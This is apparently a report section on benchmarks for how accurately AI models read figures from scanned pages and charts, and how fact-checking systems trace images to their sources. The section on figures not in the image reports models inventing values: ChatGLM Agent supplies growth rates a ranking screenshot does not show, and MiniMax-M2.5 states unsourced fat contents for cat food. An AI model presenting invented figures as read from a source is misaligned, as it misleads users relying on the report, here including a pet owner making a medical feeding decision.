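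Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.34 points from Clean to Digital and by 11.61 from Clean to Real. The models that did best on clean pages were not always the most robust. TeleOCR, a specialised parser, led on Clean with 87.16 but fell to 69.08 on Real. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 79.97 to 75.73 and came first on Real. Claude Opus 5 fell from 82.99 to 75.27, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 74.15 to 61.59. TeleOCR scores 96.87 on OmniDocBench, the field's standard test, according to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), so a near-perfect score on that test is evidently a poor guide to how accurately a model reads a photographed invoice.

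These scores cannot be converted into error rates for figures, because they have the same weakness as ROUGE-1. The published examples are more informative. GLM-OCR read a total of $426,370.00 as $420,370.00 on a clean image of a shipping document but copied the amount in words correctly, so a checker that compared the two would have caught the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a clearly legible revenue growth figure of +11% as 112% on the Digital version of a hotel dashboard, but read the Clean and Real versions correctly. Poor image quality alone therefore does not explain the error, and also reading a differently processed copy could have exposed it.

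Image orientation also affects accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* (2026), a test on Chinese financial material, reports that performance fell by more than 10% when images were rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A checker can easily avoid this loss by turning the page upright first.

A checker can avoid problems with image quality by using the text stored in a PDF, but that text can also be wrong. DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose text layer contained errors that two extraction tools reproduced. In such cases, reading the page as an image can be more accurate.

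Conversion can also damage good text. In the Gujarat accounts, the converter that Tamang and colleagues used put the digits of an interest rate in one table cell and the decimal point in the cell below, so a printed 11.00 became 1100. Errors that changed a figure's magnitude affected only 0.09% of rows with numbers, but they too were clustered. The table of loans sanctioned in perpetuity was badly affected, so a checker would probably answer a question about those loans wrongly, however well it searched.

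Figures in PDFs can be checked by reading them from both the text layer and the page image, then comparing the results. The two methods tend to make different errors, since blur can affect the image, while text extraction can move a decimal point into a neighbouring cell.

### How late-2026 models do

The 13 systems in FinCriticalED predate the current frontier models. Recent models read plain text very accurately. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.13% of characters wrong on a collection of business documents. If errors were spread evenly across characters, about 0.9% of seven-character figures such as "858,833" would contain one. At Mistral OCR v3's error rate of 1.39%, about 9% would.

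RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, keeps a running benchmark for documents used in the humanities. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 96.80 on its test with a printed English newspaper page. Because the scores are identical, the shortfall may well come from the reference transcription or the scoring. The test contains prose, though, so it doesn't measure how well the models read tables of figures.

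The most relevant recent results come from Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*. They work at LlamaIndex, a company that sells document-parsing software, so they have a commercial interest in the rankings. Their benchmark has 4,317 pages and tries to fix the problem with word overlap by making the score depend on how serious an error is. They first decided what each kind of error should cost. Changing a reported amount from $4,200 to $4,700 has to lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points out of 100, however long the page is, while a harmless change of format has to cost nothing. AI coding agents then revised the scoring code until it behaved this way, with people reviewing the changes. The final score for most kinds of content is

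score = min(content recovered, 1 − penalties for detected errors)

so a system cannot hide a wrong total behind a page of correct text. In an early version, a decimal point inserted into a table cell (35 becoming 3.5) cost the required 10 points in only 56% of the tables tested. After a revision it did so in 98%.

By this measure, the best general model was Claude Opus 5.5, with 85.7 overall and 94.1 on tables. Gemini 4 Argon scored 84.2 overall and GPT-6.1 Terra 74.3. The best specialised parser scored 90.1. Even with a table score of 94.1, a model could get many figures wrong. The average loss of 5.9 points could come from a single critical error on more than half of the tables, or from complete failure on one table in 17 and perfect transcription of the rest. The second would be much easier for a checker to deal with, because a person can spot a table that has failed completely.

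### Deciding which readings to trust

No published accuracy rate is high enough to justify accepting every figure unchecked, but having a person recheck them all would defeat the purpose of automation. Lonkar's November 2026 paper proposes a rule called selective automation, under which the system accepts some readings and sends the rest to a person. The paper is theoretical and contains no experiments.

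Lonkar argues that an average score cannot establish that a system is safe. On FinCriticalED, for example, MinerU2.5 has a higher overall accuracy than DeepSeek-OCR (94.64% against 92.67%) but gets far fewer monetary units right (54.05% against 83.53%). Lonkar therefore proposes separate pass-or-fail gates for features such as amounts, signs, units, periods and table positions. A system that fails any gate doesn't qualify for automatic processing, however good its average is.

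Each gate uses the highest error rate that is still compatible with the test results, not the rate observed. This matters most when a test finds no errors at all. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent readings is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is at most 0.1%, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.1%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

FinCriticalED has 2,930 numbers, slightly too few to show an error rate below 0.1% even if a model read every one correctly. In practice the shortfall would be much larger, because this calculation assumes independent readings. Lonkar warns that pages from one statement, or invoices based on one supplier's template, are not independent, and the clustering in the expert review also suggests that readings are not independent.

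For an individual figure, the decision depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the reading is correct, L the cost of an error, c the cost of having a person check it, and r the probability that it is still wrong after the check. Accepting the reading costs (1 − q)L on average and checking it costs c + rL, so checking is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − c/L

If an error costs $1,000, a check costs $10, and 1% of checked readings are still wrong, checking is worthwhile when the model's accuracy is below 1 − 0.01 − 0.01 = 0.98. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average accuracy is 94.02% for the name of the reporting entity and 98.59% for the number, so a person should check the name but not the number. If an error costs only $100, the threshold falls to 0.89 and neither needs checking.

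But average rates are a crude stand-in for q. The rule works well only if the system can estimate how likely each reading is to be right, and this may be the weakest part of the proposal. CLAIR-Fin's risk score, for example, did not help with this. Agreement between the image and the text layer, or between digits and an amount in words, may be a better signal than a model's own confidence, but Lonkar's paper does not test any of these.

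The proposal also limits human review to the number of cases people have time for. If no confidence threshold meets both the error limits and the review limit, the system does not qualify for automatic use. Lonkar adds that nobody should loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

### Figures that are not in the image

All of these measurements concern figures that are on the page. A model may also report a figure that isn't there. Lonkar's scheme has separate labels for content that is missing, illegible or ambiguous, and a plausible value inferred from the context does not count as a successful reading. (Estimating a value from a chart without printed numbers is a different matter, since the chart at least shows the value's approximate size.)

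In one case from *MiroEval*, a user uploaded a screenshot of Brex's ranking of the 50 fastest-growing software vendors of 2025 and asked for a report on them. The screenshot shows only names and ranks, but ChatGLM Agent's report gave growth rates, such as 1000% for Cursor and 1900% for Kling AI, as if they came from the ranking. A title that includes "fastest-growing" leads people to expect growth rates, which probably makes it easy for a model to supply them.

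In the second case, a user with a 12-year-old cat that had chronic pancreatitis and mild kidney disease uploaded medical records and ten photographs of canned food, and asked for a comparison of the products and a recommendation on which to feed first. Fat and phosphorus mattered most, but most of the photographs show no nutritional information. One label, from the brand AIXIA, lists phosphorus and sodium but not fat. MiniMax-M2.5 still reported 0.3% fat for one brand and 1.5% for another, without citing a source. Either value could be right, since the model may have seen it during training, but the photographs don't support it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better because it marked some values as unknown, but it took others from retail websites without confirming that they applied to the same regional version of the product.

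*MiroEval* caught both errors because a model first lists what each attachment contains and lacks, and a second step turns that list into questions for grading the report. The method depends on that list being accurate. If the model overlooked a nutrition panel in small print, the grader would penalise a report for citing a figure that was on the label.

FinCriticalED would not have detected either error. It checks only the facts that annotators marked on the page, so extra figures don't lower a system's score. ParseBench-2 is better suited because it includes blank public forms, on which a parser should leave the empty fields empty. With photographs, a checker could similarly ask the model whether the label gives a fat content before asking what it is.

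## Can models recover values from charts that print no numbers?

A model can copy a printed figure character by character. Many charts print no values, so the reader has to estimate each one from the position of a bar, point or line against an axis. With two labelled ticks on an ordinary axis, the calculation is

value = lower tick + (height above lower tick ÷ distance between ticks) × (upper tick − lower tick)

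On a chart of profit margins whose axis runs from 0% to 20% over 400 pixels, a bar 182 pixels tall represents 182 ÷ 400 × 20 = 9.1%, and a bar for 9.3% would be 186 pixels tall. Claude models take in images as 28-pixel patches, so the four-pixel difference is a seventh of a patch's height, and it gets smaller if the software shrinks the image. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, a small error in position can cause a much larger error in the value.

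Researchers who need values from a chart that prints no numbers often use WebPlotDigitizer, a program where they click on the axes to set the scale and then on each mark. This is reliable but slow. A model usually writes down a number with no record of any measurement.

### Removing the printed values

He, Peng and colleagues (2026) began their ExChart project, described in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, with two small tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. They first asked it to turn 200 charts into tables. It got the rows, columns and headings right for 194 of them. In four of the others it added extra rows or columns, and in two it misinterpreted a row or column.

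The other test used 50 charts, each drawn with and without printed values. With printed values, the average error was 1.3% when the model filled in the whole table at once and 1.8% when it answered for one value at a time. Without them, the errors were 7.2% and 7.4%, respectively. The model had little trouble reading a chart's layout but much more trouble estimating bar heights. This is a problem for users because a misread value, such as 38 for a bar worth 41, is harder to notice than a missing column.

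Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension* that earlier models answered far fewer questions correctly when the charts had no value labels.

### Two ways to measure the error

The errors above are percentage errors, |r − v| ÷ |v| for a true value v and a reading r, which He and colleagues average over all values. The same misreading gives a larger percentage error when the true value is smaller. If a chart runs up to 100 and the model reads 2 where the true value is 1, the error is 100%, although the reading is off by a hundredth of the chart's height.

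For their main benchmark they therefore use an adaptive percentage error, which divides by the largest value in the chart:

adaptive error = |r − v| ÷ largest value in the chart

In the same example it is 1%. The adaptive measure reflects how large an error looks on the chart, but it can make a model seem more accurate than it is. For a bar a quarter as tall as the tallest one, an adaptive error of 5% is a percentage error of 20%.

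### The ExChart benchmark

The benchmark has 3,600 charts with 33,757 values; 744 of the charts are real and the rest are synthetic. The researchers painted over any values printed on the real charts. A model receives a chart and a table with the headings filled in and the numbers left blank. Each error is capped at 100%, and if the returned table has the wrong shape, every value counts as 100% wrong.

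He and colleagues tested eleven existing models and one they trained themselves. The table shows the average adaptive error, in per cent, for some of them. Radar charts plot each quantity as a distance from the centre along its own spoke.

| Model | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExChart's trained model | 4.87 | 5.66 | 7.93 | 0.85 | 5.73 | 3.21 |
| GLM-4.5V | 5.94 | 3.83 | 5.56 | 4.79 | 9.24 | 13.03 |
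| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.72 | 3.78 | 4.35 | 2.63 | 11.58 | 28.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.49 | 10.53 | 6.43 | 5.77 | 4.59 | 8.83 |
| GPT-4o | 13.38 | 13.87 | 9.53 | 7.61 | 11.35 | 39.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.01 | 13.72 | 22.40 | 8.18 | 14.64 | 25.47 |

GLM-4.5V, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best of the existing models. Most models did worst on radar charts, which are rare and use angles and distances instead of two straight axes.

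The overall ranking depends on the mix of chart types, and company results mostly appear as bar and line charts. On those two types, the average error, weighted by the number of values, is 4.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.7% for GLM-4.5V and 6.8% for ExChart's trained model. ExChart's model has the best overall score but would have been the worst choice of the three for checking financial claims.

Some of the failures that He and colleagues describe would especially affect financial charts. Models often smoothed over a sudden spike or drop in a line, which may be what a claim is about. They tended to get values wrong after a bar of zero height. They also often miscounted digits when axis labels ran above 100,000. Huawei's revenue chart, in millions of yuan, is in that range, and a dropped digit would turn 858,833 into about 86,000.

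Errors were also larger towards the end of a model's output. He and colleagues suspect that a model bases each estimate partly on the values it has already written, so mistakes accumulate. But asking for one value at a time did not help in their small test. The last entries in a table may instead be harder to read, and reordering the rows would test this.

### Training a model to read axes first

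To reduce the error, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, in two stages. In the first, it learned to give the coordinates of a single point in an image, with 40,000 examples for straight axes and 40,000 for circular ones. In the second, it learned to produce whole tables from 50,000 synthetic charts. The stages are meant to follow the way a person learns how axes work before extracting data from a full chart.

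Training reduced the error from 16.01% to 4.87%, but much of that improvement came from better formatting. Before training, about one table in ten had the wrong shape, and by a rough calculation these tables account for 9 of the 16 points of error. Errors in reading the chart fell from about 7 points to 4. The evidence for the first stage is also mixed, since skipping it raised the overall error to 5.94% but lowered the error on line charts from 7.93% to 6.69%.

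He and colleagues do not consider the trained model reliable enough to work unsupervised, so they built a program that lets people correct its output. The user clicks on the axes to set the scale, the program draws the model's values over the chart as movable markers, and the user drags any marker that is off. Twelve people each corrected 24 real charts until an experimenter confirmed that every marker was in the right place. Charts with six values took 31 seconds on average and charts with fifteen took 33, so most of the time probably went on setting the scale. Participants rated their satisfaction with the corrected data at 4.92 out of 5 and the accuracy of the model's raw output at 3.67. The study had no comparison group using an ordinary digitising tool, so it does not show how much time the method saves.

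### Newer models

The models in the ExChart tests date from 2024 and 2025. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models, most of them newer, on real figures from biology preprints whose authors had also published the underlying data. Each of the 1,119 questions asks for one value, and the reference answer comes from the data file.

| Model | Within 5% of the true value | Within 2% |
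|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

These tolerances are relative to the value itself, so for small values they are stricter than ExChart's measure. People are still more precise. When the reviewers checked the 1,205 candidate questions with WebPlotDigitizer, their readings matched the data file to within 2% on 89% of them. They flagged the other 131 because their reading was further off or the target was unclear.

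The questions are probably easier than average. The software that wrote them favored large, uncrowded marks, and it discarded a question if its own reading of the figure was off by more than about 15%. This check was meant to catch mismatched data files, but it may also have removed some hard charts.

Models repeatedly made two kinds of mistake. On logarithmic axes, they recognised the scale but placed values badly between the ticks, as when one read 252.59 as 300. They also reported the value of a labelled tick when the mark lay elsewhere. One bar had a value of 4.99 and visibly extended past the last label on the axis, which was 4. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4, and only three answered 5. This mistake is dangerous for a checker because a round number looks plausible.

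Other tests also show progress, though on easier or smaller material. *Material Database Agent* (2026) compared models from 2024 to 2026 on one plot of a material's properties and reports much smaller errors for recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison rests on five readings. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested models on synthetic charts from the PlotQA dataset, using a score that rewards right numbers and penalises wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% when readings could be up to 5% off and 82.8% when the limit was 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 89.0% to 74.8%. The score ignores which series a number belongs to, so a model that swapped two companies' revenues throughout would get the same score as one that assigned them correctly.

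### Which claims a chart reading can decide

A chart that can be read only with an error of about 5% is still good enough for some uses but not others. Suppose an axis runs to 20% and any reading may be off by one percentage point either way.

| Claim | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The margin fell by half | 16%, then 14% | WRONG |
| The margin was above 5% | 9.3% | RIGHT |
| The margin was 9.1% | 9.3% | UNKNOWN |
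| The margin rose | 9.3%, then 10.1% | UNKNOWN |

In the first case, even if both readings are off in the worst direction, the value falls from 17% to 13%, which is a drop of less than a quarter. In the third, the true value could be anywhere from 8.3% to 10.3%, so the chart is compatible with 9.1% but cannot confirm it. A viewer can sometimes settle the last claim without any numbers by seeing which of two neighbouring bars is taller.

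Claims about change are harder to check because they combine two readings. Huawei's revenue rose by 19.1% between 2018 and 2019. If a model read each year's bar to within 5% of its true value, the growth it calculated could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. If it read each bar to within 2%, the range would still be 14% to 24%. Either range would refute a claim that revenue doubled or fell, but not a claim that it grew by 15%. If the model misjudged the scale of the whole axis, both readings would be off by the same proportion and the growth rate would still be right. Carstensen gives a similar example from medicine, where two groups have averages of 20 and 22 and a standard deviation of 5. The standardised difference between them is 0.40, but readings 5% off in opposite directions could make it anything from −0.02 to 0.82.

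Individual readings can also be further off than the average error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in *PlotGround*, was more than 5% off on one question in eight. A checker that used it and marked a claim WRONG whenever the reading differed by more than 5% would reject about an eighth of the true claims about single values. The checker would need a wider margin, or a second reading by another method, before marking a claim WRONG.

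### From readings to verdicts

In *MEVER*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks claims against charts and their captions without extracting the values first. It finds the relevant chart in a collection, combines the representations of the image and the caption, compares them with the claim, and outputs a label and a written explanation. To test it, they made AIChartClaim, a set of 1,200 claims about 300 charts from AI papers. Half are true and half are false.

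MEVER's macro F1, a score similar to accuracy that weights both labels equally, was 71.6% on AIChartClaim and 64.3% on ChartCheck, the dataset of real charts on which people reached 95.7% accuracy. Without the images, it scored 66.3% and 61.6%. The charts therefore added only three to five points, and most of the system's performance came from the wording of the claim and the caption.

GPT-4o scored only 51.0% and 43.9% in the same comparison, but this is weak evidence that MEVER is better than a general model. The older GPT-4V scored above 70% on both of ChartCheck's test sets in the evaluation by Islam and colleagues, so GPT-4o should have done far better. MEVER also has no UNKNOWN label for these charts, so it would have to guess whether a margin was 9.1% or 9.3%.

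*Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same data as tables and as charts to isolate the effect of the chart. Eleven of the twelve open models did better with tables. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86.3% with tables and 68.5% with charts. On a sample of 50 claims, one person scored 94% with tables and another 96% with charts.

Part of the gap may arise after the model has taken in the image. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the correct verdict from the internal states of three of these models. On basic bar charts, a classifier for InternVL3-8B got 82.7% of the verdicts right, while the model itself got 56.2%. The model's internal states contained useful information about the chart that had little effect on its answer. Asking the model to describe the chart first helped InternVL3-8B but made the two Qwen models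 worse. Kumar and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, and the models are small and from 2025.

Real claims from research papers offer a more realistic test. In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) took sentences from published papers and made them false by editing the figure or table, for example by swapping two entries in a chart's legend. The sentences didn't change, so a system can't spot a false claim from its wording. Most of the chart edits test whether a model can tell which line is which, not whether it can read a value precisely. All eleven models they tested had difficulty with charts, while the best came close to human performance on tables.

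By November 2026, 14 teams had entered a competition on this dataset, and the best systems judged both the original and the edited evidence correctly for 98.1% of claims. According to Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, the six top-ranked systems all exploited the pairing of the evidence, typically by comparing the two versions and giving them opposite labels. Someone checking a claim has only one version. The best system that judged each version separately got both right for 73.8% of claims, over charts and tables together. It got 86.5% of individual judgements right, which is a better guide to how it would do on a single claim.

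### Using the data instead of the chart

Measuring the image gives more accurate values than estimating by eye. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave 500 of their questions to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5, together with the paper's text and figures. The agent typically enlarged the relevant part of the figure and measured pixel positions with code. Its answers were within 5% of the true value 90.0% of the time. The same model scored 74.4% on the full benchmark in a single attempt, but the questions and image sizes differed, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

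When the agent had the data file instead of the figures, it scored 97.4%, and the cost per question fell from $0.41 to $0.11. When it had both, it opened the data file for 492 of the 500 questions and looked at a figure for only 20.

However, Zhang and colleagues found eight charts that appeared to contradict the published data behind them, including one with a bar that ended at about 7.7 where the data file gave 8.28. GPT-5.6 Sol's readings matched the chart in all eight cases, so an accurate reading does not establish that the chart is right.

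## How do systems find the source behind an image, and what does a match prove?

A checker that reads a figure correctly knows only what the image shows. To determine whether the image is a faithful copy, the checker has to find the document or photograph it came from.

### Searching with words and with the image

A checker can search with words or with the image itself. In a text search, it turns the claim into queries such as "Huawei annual report 2019 revenue" and gets pages with matching wording. In a reverse image search, it submits the image to a service such as Google Lens, which returns web pages containing the same picture or a similar one.

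In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, Ullrich and Drchal (2026) describe a simple system that searches by both text and image. For the text search, it cuts a collection of web pages into chunks of 2,048 characters, finds the 20 chunks whose embeddings are closest to the claim's, and keeps seven that are relevant and don't repeat one another. For the image search, it sends each of the claim's images to Google Lens, which returns up to 30 pages. It drops pages that are newer than the claim or whose text it can't extract, and keeps the first nine that remain. GPT-5.1 then receives the claim, its images and the text from both searches, with a note on which pages carried a similar picture. It writes its evidence and a verdict in a single call, which costs 1.3 cents on average.

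Reverse image search suits photographs, which contain few searchable words and often appear in misleading contexts. A screenshot of a financial table contains many searchable words and numbers, and its source is usually a PDF or web page that doesn't include the screenshot as a picture. A reverse image search will therefore probably find other people's posts of the same screenshot and miss the original document, such as an annual report.

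### Searching company filings

General web search may list news articles ahead of the document they rely on. For companies listed in the United States, a checker can go straight to EDGAR, the Securities and Exchange Commission's public database of company filings. The agents in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) can search both EDGAR and Google. According to *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the EDGAR search tool accepts keywords, form types, company registration numbers and a range of dates. It returns a list of filings with links, so the agent still has to open the right one and find the table.

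*FinAgentBench* (2025) tests choosing a document and finding the right passage in it as separate skills. A model first ranks five types of document by how likely they are to answer a question, then ranks passages within the chosen document. The type matters because a company can report the same year's revenue first in a press release filed on form 8-K and later in its audited annual report, form 10-K.

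*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the search step. It took 53 searches that an agent had made through a paid index of EDGAR and reran them on the SEC's own search service. For the 40 searches that returned results on both services, the overlap (shared results divided by all distinct results) averaged 0.85, and 21 of the result lists were identical. The SEC's service also returned all 81 main documents that the paid index had found from the companies named in the queries. An agent's access to a company's own filings therefore depends little on which of the two services it uses. But both services could miss the same filing, and the comparison doesn't show whether the agent searched for the right thing.

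Finding the right filing can also be easier than finding the relevant passage in it. *IPO Finance Agent* (2026) asked questions about SpaceX's registration statement, the long document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. The usual method of cutting a filing into fixed-size chunks did not work on a document this long, so the researchers had to attach a description to each chunk saying which part of the filing it belonged to.

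All of this evidence concerns American filings. EDGAR does not hold Huawei's annual report, for example, because Huawei has no shares listed in the United States. The results also do not show how well an agent would find a figure from a national statistical office, where the difficulty is often choosing among similar series, such as unemployment with and without seasonal adjustment.

### AVerImaTeC

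AVerImaTeC tests the whole search on real claims that combine text with images. Cao and colleagues built it from 2,353 articles by professional fact-checkers. One annotator extracted each claim and rewrote it to make sense without the article. Another turned the article's reasoning into questions and answers, citing only web pages older than the claim. A third, who had not seen the article, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, the claim went back for more evidence, and the researchers dropped it if they still disagreed. This left 1,297 claims with an average of 2.92 questions each.

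A 2020 Facebook post claimed that a photograph showed Kamala Harris with her parents. The photograph was taken at a gala in 2016, her mother died in 2009, and the couple pictured were supporters. Neither date refutes the claim alone, but together they show that the woman in the photograph could not be her mother.

The date limit stops a system from finding a published fact-check and copying its verdict. This makes sense for a benchmark, but a checker in everyday use should accept later evidence, including corrections.

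The score depends on the evidence as well as the verdict:

score = claims with the right verdict and evidence recall of at least 0.3 ÷ all claims

Evidence recall is the share of the annotators' evidence that the system also found, as judged by a language model. For a verdict to count, the system must find at least one piece of evidence if the claim has three, or two if it has four. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, which make up 78.1% of the test set, so without this condition a system could get that share of verdicts right by always answering "refuted".

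The best version of the original baseline, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 17%. The same model scored 82% when given the annotators' evidence, so most of its failures came from the search. Reverse image search found no page older than the claim for about 13% of images, and many of the pages it did find were social media posts that the software could not read. Models also tended to re-examine an image to answer questions about it when a person would have searched for its origin.

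### The 2026 competition

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition using this dataset. The organisers gave teams a stored collection of web pages for each claim, so nobody had to pay for searches. For the test set, the organisers' text queries produced 786,022 web addresses, but they could extract text from only 64%. Six teams entered the final test.

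Jung, Yoon and Park (2026) describe the winning system in *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*. They repaired the page collection before searching it, because some entries were empty and others held only a login prompt, a menu or a cookie notice. Reopening these pages in an automated browser raised the average number of usable documents per claim from 1,429 to 1,789. On the development set, the repair improved evidence recall by three to four points with each of three models.

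ADA-AGGR came second. It runs every search method on every claim, because a model that picks one method can pick the wrong one (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026, *Take It All*). AIC CTU (Ullrich and Drchal) came third, and REVEAL (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) came fifth.

| System | Evidence recall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ADA-AGGR | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| AIC CTU | 32.5% | 34.7% |
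| REVEAL | 27.7% | 23.6% |
| Baseline | 17.1% | 11.4% |

The top two teams are only three claims apart, so their order could easily be due to chance. The evidence score is also a rough measure. When people rated how well the systems' evidence covered the annotators' evidence, their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.50 but with the automatic score at only 0.31. For VILLAIN's evidence, the correlation with the automatic score was 0.06. Even so, the human ratings largely supported the overall ranking of the teams.

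REVEAL's low score shows what can happen when a system searches mainly for evidence against a claim. It runs four queries and gives each a weight. The claim with words like "hoax" and "fact check" added gets a weight of 3, a question written by the model gets 2, the plain claim gets 1.5, and a hypothetical piece of evidence gets 1. It then ranks pages by

score = sum over queries of weight ÷ (60 + the page's rank for that query)

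A page ranked first for the plain claim gets 1.5 ÷ 61 = 0.0246 from that query, while a page ranked 61st for the "hoax" query gets 3 ÷ 121 = 0.0248. The second page therefore ranks higher if neither appears in any other list. REVEAL scored on none of the roughly 49 true claims in the test set, while the much weaker baseline scored on 29% of them. In one case from the development set, REVEAL rejected a claim that a Finnish rock had stood in place for 11,000 years because a source gave 11,500. Giving the "hoax" query more weight would work poorly for financial figures, since an annual report that confirms a figure won't contain the word "hoax".

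These results say very little about figures in general. Only 1.4% of the test claims, which is five claims, are numerical.

### When images help

In ADA-AGGR's tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, searching with the claim's image helped much more when the query also included the claim's words. The full system scored 33.6% on the development set. The score fell to 11.8% without the combined image-and-text search and to 17.1% without the text search, but only to 32.5% without the image-only search. Removing the image-only search also cut the running time from 475 to 266 seconds per claim. That search compared embeddings of stored images, so the result may not apply to Google Lens. Ullrich and Drchal did not test their system without Google Lens, so its contribution there is unknown.

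Adding a picture to the evidence a system has found can make its verdict worse. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) gave four models text evidence chosen by fact-checkers for 2,442 written claims, then added either the fact-checkers' image or one that software had retrieved. The last column of the table shows the accuracy if someone could choose the best of these set-ups for each claim.

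| Model | Text only | With fact-checkers' image | With retrieved image | Best choice per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-V | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 59.0% |

Three of the models lost less than one point when given the fact-checkers' own image. Retrieved images did more harm. The last column exaggerates what a good selection method could achieve, because it also counts cases where a model changed its answer for no good reason and happened to be right.

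On a separate validation set, adding an image corrected 51 of GPT-4o's verdicts and made 61 correct ones wrong. Two annotators judged 80 of these 112 images unnecessary, typically because they repeated the text or were only portraits of someone in the story. Images were necessary when they contained something the text did not, such as a frame from *The Simpsons* that settled whether a scene had occurred.

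The researchers then built AMuFC, in which one model writes an assessment of whether the image is needed and another uses that assessment to reach a verdict. With the fact-checkers' evidence, this raised accuracy from 56.3% to 61.2%. Removing the images that the first model classified as unnecessary raised it to only 57.4%, so most of the gain came from the written assessment, which may have helped the second model analyze the claim as well as the image.

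VILLAIN's agents look at retrieved images while analysing the evidence, but the model that gives the verdict receives only the original claim and its image, plus written questions and answers. All of the evidence that VILLAIN submitted was text.

A checker still cannot ignore a screenshot of a table, because the image itself is the evidence. In ADA-AGGR's own tests, shrinking images by a factor of eight barely changed the score (33.1% against 33.6%) and made the system six times as fast. The same shrinking would reduce a 20-pixel-tall digit in a financial screenshot to 2.5 pixels, making it unreadable.

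### What agreement proves

In the Huawei case, the match between the screenshot and the annual report shows only what the company published. That is enough to confirm a claim that Huawei *reported* revenue of 858,833 million yuan, but not a claim that it *earned* that amount, because the accounts could be wrong. An auditor's opinion is evidence on whether they are right, but the checker gets it from the annual report, not the screenshot.

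The match can still catch a misread digit, much as comparing a PDF's text layer with its page image can.

Copies of a source shouldn't count as extra evidence. If a source is 19 times as likely to give a figure when it is true as when it is false, and the checker starts at even odds, that source raises the probability that the figure is true to 19/20, or 95%. A second source of the same quality that obtained the figure separately raises the odds to 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. But if the second source copied the first, it would give the same figure whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at 95%, however many copies there are.

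Two sources are independent on a figure if an error in one would probably not have appeared in the other. If Huawei's accountants had made a mistake in its revenue, a news story, a financial data website and an encyclopaedia entry would all repeat it, because their figures come from the annual report. A customer's own accounts of what it paid Huawei would not repeat the mistake, but they would cover only part of the total.

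To apply the test, a checker has to trace each figure back to whoever first counted or measured it. When sources don't say where they got a figure, shared mistakes are a good clue. Two articles that both call Huawei's operating profit its net profit probably have a common source, whereas two that both give 858,833 million may have found it separately, since it is the published figure.

The earliest copy of a picture that a search finds shows the latest date the picture could have been taken. For example, a picture on a page from 2016 can't show an event from 2020. That copy may not be the original, and failing to find an older one doesn't show that the picture is new. The number of matches mostly reflects how widely people have shared the picture.

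### Forged screenshots and documents

A checker can reject a false claim without recognising that the screenshot behind it is forged. If someone changes 858,833 to 958,833 in a screenshot of Huawei's results, the checker can catch the error by comparing the figure with the annual report, even if the screenshot is legible and its figures add up.

Forgeries of documents that never existed are harder, because there is nothing to compare them with. How much a failed search proves depends on how often the search misses genuine items. Suppose one image in ten is a fabrication and no older copy of a fabrication exists. If the search also fails for 13% of genuine images, as in AVerImaTeC, the probability that an image with no match is a fabrication is

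0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13) ≈ 46%

This isn't enough for a verdict of WRONG. If a search of a complete register missed only 1% of genuine filings, the same calculation would give 92%. A missing annual report is therefore strong evidence of forgery when the law requires the company to file one on EDGAR, and much weaker evidence when the company only had to post it on a website.

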